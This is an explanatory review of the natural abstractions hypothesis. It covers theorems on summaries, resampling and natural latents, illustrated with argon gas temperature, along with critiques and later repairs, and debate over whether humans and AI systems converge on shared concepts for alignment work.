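Readers noticed conditions that Wentworth had left out. One pointed out that a single real number can encode any list of real numbers, so counting dimensions means little without restricting the summary further, for example by requiring it to be smooth. Another noted that the range of possible values must not depend on Θ. If measurements are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is a sufficient statistic, although the distribution isn't in the exponential family. The volume of the argon box raises the same problem, which is a good reason to treat it as background.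 If an observer didn't know where one wall was, the position of the atom furthest in that direction would contain everything the atoms' positions reveal about the wall's location.

Applying gKPD to the resampling result gives Wentworth's formula, with X⁰ in place of X_H, if the exceptions are set aside. Wentworth listed the exceptions as one shortcoming, but he was more concerned that, in realistic systems, the information that approximately survives resampling might not be the information that reaches distant places. The two match in the limit of perfect conservation and infinite distance, but he had no efficient way to compare them in large finite systems.

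The five particles sharing 3 units of energy show another difficulty with finite systems. Any four of the energies determine the fifth, so each particle depends on all the others and the distribution doesn't split into local pieces. This dependence fades only as the number of particles grows.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth asked why the useful distributions always seem to have constraints on expected values, when constraints could take many forms. The gKPD theorem links such distributions to short summaries, which he described as "putting a big ole spotlight on the question", but it doesn't answer it. The mixing argument partly does, because expected values are linear in the probabilities.

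### Results for infinite systems

In 2023 Soares published a critical review of this work. He shared the hope that everyday concepts might resemble energy in a gas, but thought the mathematics gave it little support. He objected that the Telephone Theorem applies only to an infinite chain and that its conclusion is not the limit of anything useful about finite chains. Soares also offered a counterexample to a related theorem, and Wentworth replied that the theorem needed infinitely many distinct variables. Soares protested that "There are only finitely many windows!" and also built an infinite example in which the mutual information differed from the limit of its finite approximations.

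Soares also considered the interesting part of gKPD a fairly shallow consequence of an overly strong assumption. The theorem does assume that a short summary exists, so it can't show that a tree or a window has one.

Soares's objection about infinity matters little for the argon, because the error from treating a mole of atoms as infinite is far too small to measure. But he wrote that he already knew how to identify abstractions like energy in such well-behaved cases, and nobody has worked out the corresponding error for windows. Soares still thought someone could probably repair the theorem.

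Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made a similar criticism in *Natural Abstractions*, for which Chan also wrote a formal proof of the Telephone Theorem. They objected that the theorems concern infinite limits while people use abstractions in finite settings, and that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth agreed with both points. He explained that he had kept his proofs informal because he didn't yet know the right way to handle finite approximations, and later added that the finite case was harder than he had expected. He also withdrew an assumption he had carried over from physics, that a system would have few deterministic constraints, and called it arguably false in general.

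Wentworth and the critics disagreed about another objection, that the results depend on which variables are resampled. Wentworth answered that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into small neighbouring regions. One critic replied that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, a reasonable description that mixes all the positions together.

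### Repairs since 2023

In May 2023 Wentworth published the Lightcone Theorem, which holds exactly for finite systems. It also uses resampling, but each step updates only variables that aren't neighbours of each other, and each new value depends only on that variable's neighbours, so influence spreads at most one link per step. After T steps, parts of the system at least 2T links apart are exactly independent, given the starting state.

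That starting state is as large as the system, so the theorem doesn't provide a short summary. One reader objected that the theorem discards only information that could never have mattered. Wentworth replied that resampling also destroys much of the information in the starting state, and that he hoped to keep only what survives. How to approximate that information and represent it compactly was still an open question. He also wrote that he no longer thought the maximum entropy form he had hoped for a year earlier "actually works", although he still hoped to derive a less tidy version.

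His later work with David Lorell focuses on natural latents, which are hidden variables that make the parts of a system independent and can be inferred from each part. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* calls the exact form of the second condition, redundancy, too restrictive for practical use, so Wentworth and Lorell needed theorems that tolerate small errors.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* presented a theorem in August 2025 that can be illustrated with the argon. Let X₁ and X₂ be two separate regions of the gas and Λ a hidden variable such as the temperature. Suppose Λ is redundant, meaning that each region alone reveals as much about it as both do together, to within an error ε. Now replace Λ with a new value drawn from its distribution given X₂ alone. The theorem stated that the new variable would still be redundant, with an error of at most 9ε.

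Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof. It scaled all the errors down until an approximation for small differences seemed to apply, but this shrank the probabilities along with the differences between them, so the relative differences never became small. They also found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and in further examples the growth had no upper limit. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the refutation and said there was a more than 80% chance that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

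Lorell (2025) proved a replacement theorem that October in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The failed theorem used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure errors, which can grow without limit when an outcome that is likely under one distribution has a very small probability under the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average and never exceeds 1 bit. With this measure, each of the new variable's errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors, which includes the error in treating the two regions as independent given Λ.

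Lorell wasn't sure that this was the right measure. One commenter defended the old measure because it captures how much worse predictions get when they use the wrong distribution, which any capable mind would want to minimize. The new theorem applies to finite systems, but it allows distributions of any shape, so it doesn't re-establish the maxent formula.

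## From temperature to concepts shared by humans and AI

To illustrate the hope behind natural abstractions, Nate Soares imagined numbering the particles in a box of gas and trying to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. Someone who knew the starting microstate precisely enough and could simulate every collision would get the right answer. Because the gas is chaotic, anyone else can do no better than the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, which is the maximum-entropy distribution for the gas's average energy.

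A forecaster who knows little physics will do worse than this and can improve by learning more. Once it has learned enough to match this forecast, extra intelligence doesn't help until it is enough for a nearly perfect simulation. Soares called the range in between "a vast barren plateau". It contains no "double-energy" for a cleverer mind to discover. A superintelligence predicting particle 57 therefore needs the energy of the gas, or something equivalent, just as a human physicist does.

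If everyday concepts were like energy in this respect, ontology identification would be easier, because researchers would know in advance some of what a capable AI's model must contain. *The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his research, relies on this. Under the plan, researchers would search an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then point the AI's problem-solving at it. Soares had mainly hoped to influence which concepts an AI learns, and he credited Wentworth with the idea of recognising them afterwards.

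The example shows only that the AI needs the information. It might not keep that information in any single variable that a human could find.

### Temperature as a natural latent

The standard example of a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observations are the microstates of well-separated chunks of the gas. A latent, or hidden variable, has to meet two conditions to count as natural:

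- **Mediation:** given the latent, the chunks are independent of one another.
- **Redundancy:** each chunk alone is enough to determine the latent.

Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. For a latent Λ and chunks X₁, X₂ and so on, approximate redundancy means

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the entropy that Λ still has for someone who knows everything about chunk i.

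Two separate cubic centimetres of the argon each contain about 6 × 10¹⁷ atoms. If the atoms in one cube are fast, an observer who doesn't yet know the temperature can infer that those in the other probably are too. Temperature mediates this connection almost entirely, so once the observer knows the temperature, only about a trillionth of a bit of it remains. That remainder exists because the box has a fixed energy and particle count, so any excess in one cube means slightly less elsewhere.

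The average kinetic energy of n atoms gives the temperature with a relative error of √(2/(3n)). This error is about one part in a billion, or 0.3 millionths of a kelvin, for one cube and 82% for a single atom. The chunks therefore have to be much larger than atoms for the temperature to be redundant across them.

Even a cube can't determine the exact temperature, which has infinitely many digits, so the entropy condition makes sense only for a rounded value. If the observer rounds to the nearest thousandth of a kelvin, a cube leaves an average of only about 0.0008 bits of uncertainty, because the true temperature is rarely close enough to a rounding boundary to make the rounded value uncertain.

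But rounding weakens mediation, because both cubes also give information about digits that the rounded value omits. They still share about 9 bits of information through those digits. Rounding to the nearest millionth of a kelvin reduces this to about 0.2 bits but raises the uncertainty about the rounded value to about 0.8 bits. Larger cubes would have the same trade-off at a finer scale. The exact temperature mediates and a coarsely rounded one is redundant, but no rounding satisfies both conditions perfectly. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's description of temperature as an approximate natural latent.

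Which latent is natural also depends on which chunks are chosen. In another of Wentworth's examples, two cylinders of gas at different temperatures push against each other through their pistons. At equilibrium the two gases have the same pressure but different temperatures, while chunks within one cylinder share both. If a gas freezes into a rigid solid, the solid's position and orientation become natural latents, because one can tell from each piece roughly where the others are.

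### Translating between two agents

The main theorem in Wentworth and Lorell is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The proof is short in the exact case. Given the mediator's value, the two chunks are independent, yet both must still give the same value for the redundant variable. Two independent readings are certain to agree only if just one value is possible, so the mediator determines the redundant variable.

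The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the batches usually agree. Someone who sees only one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. For the argon, the same bound means that any variable that fully mediates between the two cubes determines the temperature to the nearest thousandth of a kelvin, with at most about 0.0016 bits of uncertainty.

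A second theorem concerns translation between two agents, Alice and Bob. It makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the chunks.
- They divide what they observe into the same chunks.
- Each agent's latent mediates between those chunks.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses the full microstate of the first cube as his latent. This is trivially a mediator, because once he knows everything about the first cube, learning about the second adds nothing to his knowledge of it. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from the first cube alone. Bob could equally have chosen the second cube, so her latent must be computable from either cube on its own, which is the redundancy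 condition.

In that case Bob has 3.6 × 10¹⁸ coordinates and no variable called temperature, but Alice can still use his coordinates to calculate the average kinetic energy, and from that the temperature.

The assumption of equal predictions is easier to accept for a gas than for most things, because on Soares's plateau a human and a superintelligence would make the same long-range forecasts. A superintelligence might predict trees or people much better than humans do, and the guarantee would then cover only the observations on which the two still agreed.

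A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only when the chunks are independent given some feature that can be determined with certainty from any one of them. Three flips of a biased coin don't have even a good approximate one, because the flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip isn't enough to work out the bias.

The theorems guarantee that a translation exists, but it might be extremely complicated, and they don't provide a way to find a latent inside a trained neural network. Wentworth told AXRP that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally, with only apparent noise in between. He expects training to favour more orderly systems, though neither theorem shows this, because training tends to select strategies that keep working when the data or the system's parameters change slightly.

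*The Plan* lists other gaps. Natural latents show which information has to pass between parts of a system, but not how to represent it. For example, they might pick out pressure, volume and temperature without giving the law that connects them, PV = NkT. Wentworth considers the physical side of the theory much better understood than how networks store the structure of their environment.

### Observers with different senses and goals

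Two agents might not divide the world into the same chunks. Martín Soto raised a version of this problem after Wentworth told him that the usual state variables would summarise everything useful even for an agent that cares where one particular particle is. Soto replied that one can group microstates by pressure or by the particle's position, and that the two groupings are unrelated, so knowing the pressure gives no clue to the position.

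Both are right about the argon. A day from now, particle 57 is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, so the volume helps to predict its position, but neither the pressure nor anything else the observer could realistically measure today does.

Wentworth replied that an observer can't choose which large-scale facts to track, because measurements of limited precision already pick out pressure, volume and temperature. The observer can only choose whether to discard some of that information too. An agent that cares only about the tenth binary digit of the particle's position can discard all of it, since it can't predict that digit better than chance.

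Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, and possibly on its goals, and Wentworth agreed. Even the argon is a mixture of isotopes: about 1 atom in 300 of natural argon is the light isotope argon-36, and almost all the rest are argon-40. An observer who can tell them apart with a mass spectrometer has at least two conserved particle counts to track instead of one.

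Soto then asked why this didn't threaten Wentworth's plans for AI, since a trained system might develop a goal involving "molecular squiggles" and reshape its concepts around them. Wentworth answered with the example of a game whose players don't learn how to win until late in the game. Until then, they do best by gathering resources and information that would help with almost any objective. He argued that goals of this kind reward general intelligence, including the ability to learn new abstractions when they become useful. Humans could therefore learn the AI's concepts, and the AI would probably already track the most widely useful human ones. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments.

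*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post from later in 2024, argues more directly against the hypothesis, claiming that minds converge on the same concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it watches the same scene as a system with a colour camera.

The post also describes a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, in which an agent moves a cursor and switches pixels between black and white. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but if limited to a short program, it will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another agent, with the same senses and limits, scores points for a white rim and a black central square, so it will probably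 form the concepts "rim" and "centre" instead. The post concludes that convergence requires similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. A hypothesis with all those conditions comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds form identical concepts.

Wentworth accepted only the condition about environments. He replied that agents with different senses can still converge if they are capable enough, as humans did when they found uses for infrared and radio waves they can't perceive. He also rejected the condition about similar goals and constraints, and said that a failure to converge across different ones would be a standard way to falsify his hypothesis. But the goals must reward general-purpose capabilities, and the agent must acquire those capabilities. An agent could in principle reason without natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything in detail, but this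 would take exponentially more resources.

The pixel game is a weak counterexample to the claim about redundant information. The pixels start out random and don't affect one another, so no part of the grid contains information about any other part. As one commenter noted, the halves and the rim come from the scoring rules. If both agents played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. The game does show that a concept can be useful to an agent without being natural in Wentworth's sense.

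Wentworth's reply makes his hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can always say a system that failed to converge wasn't capable enough. He did predict, though, that each environment would have a discrete set of natural abstractions, so even weaker, narrow agents would choose from that set instead of using concepts spread along a continuum.

### Windows, dogs and documents

Wentworth also has an argument for shared everyday concepts that doesn't depend on gases. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and learning an arbitrary rule for which of them show an apple would take about that many labelled examples. Babies need only one or two to learn a word, as he pointed out on the AXRP podcast. They must already have a short list of things a word could plausibly mean, and it must be roughly the same list adults have. This is good evidence that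 humans share a way of dividing up the world, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because humans also share a type of brain.

Soares expected "window" to be a much messier concept than energy. He understood Wentworth to define it as whatever someone who forgot everything about one window could work out from the others. This seemed circular, since one must already know what counts as a window. Wentworth has answered the same worry about dogs by comparing concepts to clusters. A clustering program assigns objects to groups using its current description of each group, updates the descriptions using the new assignments, and repeats. Each step depends on the other, but the process usually settles on one of a few solutions. A reader replied that someone still has to decide which properties to compare, and that looking at fur or barking already assumes some idea of a dog. Wentworth agreed that this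 was a separate problem. He expects any wide selection of properties to give much the same good clusters.

Redundancy is also harder to find in a dog than in a gas. A cubic centimetre of the argon is enough to measure the temperature of the whole box, but a single atom from a dog could equally have come from a cat or an elephant. A dog's DNA helps, but the reader who raised this problem also described a precisely engineered nanomachine in which no small part shows what the whole machine is doing. Wentworth called this an active topic of research. One idea is to require only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog. The obvious version fails because one can construct artificial systems in which any 2% of the parts are enough to recover a message, although no single part carries any information about it.

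Soares guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind used would depend heavily on its design, training and goals. He was therefore less optimistic than Wentworth about using natural abstractions to describe human values. Another commenter noted that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems good but is actually bad", and researchers would have to tell the two apart inside a network. A reader of *The Plan* doubted that concepts such as "love" and "humor" would be natural for an AI, because they may depend on how human minds work.

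Some concepts aren't about physical objects. A commenter on Wentworth's billiard-ball post considered a sheet of paper with writing on it. The theory easily accounts for the sheet's weight of 72 grams, but less easily for descriptions of the writing such as "surreal", "technical" or "accurate". If the text describes an ancient event for which little evidence remains, its accuracy may no longer make any predictable difference to the physical world, yet people still understand what it would mean for it to be accurate.

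Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems doesn't account for every human concept, but maintained that the broader idea of information relevant far away does. He distinguished statements that describe a person's model of a tree, such as "this tree is 8 meters tall", from statements that describe how well that model matches the tree, such as "this tree's height next year is unpredictable". Concepts like "accurate" require models of other models. He expects his framework to apply to them too, but he didn't work out an example.

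Wentworth's theory defines abstraction through probabilities. He told AXRP that it "does not handle" mathematical ideas such as groups and fields at all, although they are clearly natural abstractions. He thought the solution would probably come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the mappings between them, but doubted that anyone yet understood it well enough.

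In 2026 a critic with a background in physics and philosophy argued that even the gas example depends on the observer's choices. Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts microstates, but positions and velocities vary continuously, so a physicist must first divide their values into cells. Classical mechanics doesn't determine the size of the cells. The critic concluded that different divisions could produce different "natural" variables.

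This objection is weak for the argon's state variables, because smaller cells raise the calculated entropy by the same amount at every temperature and volume and don't change the energy, volume or particle count. The critic also noted that temperature has no single microscopic definition, since a gas of photons has a temperature but its particles have no mass. Measurements of separate chunks of such a gas can still give the same temperature, but a researcher looking for the concept inside an AI couldn't rely on one formula for every system.

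The critic's explanation for existing similarities between AI systems is a more serious challenge. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations, and consider convergence largely the default. But those networks learn mostly from photographs and text that humans produced about things that interest them. The critic argues that this shared material and the networks' similar designs are enough to explain the resemblance. A system trained only on quantum simulations or protein folding might form concepts with no human counterpart.
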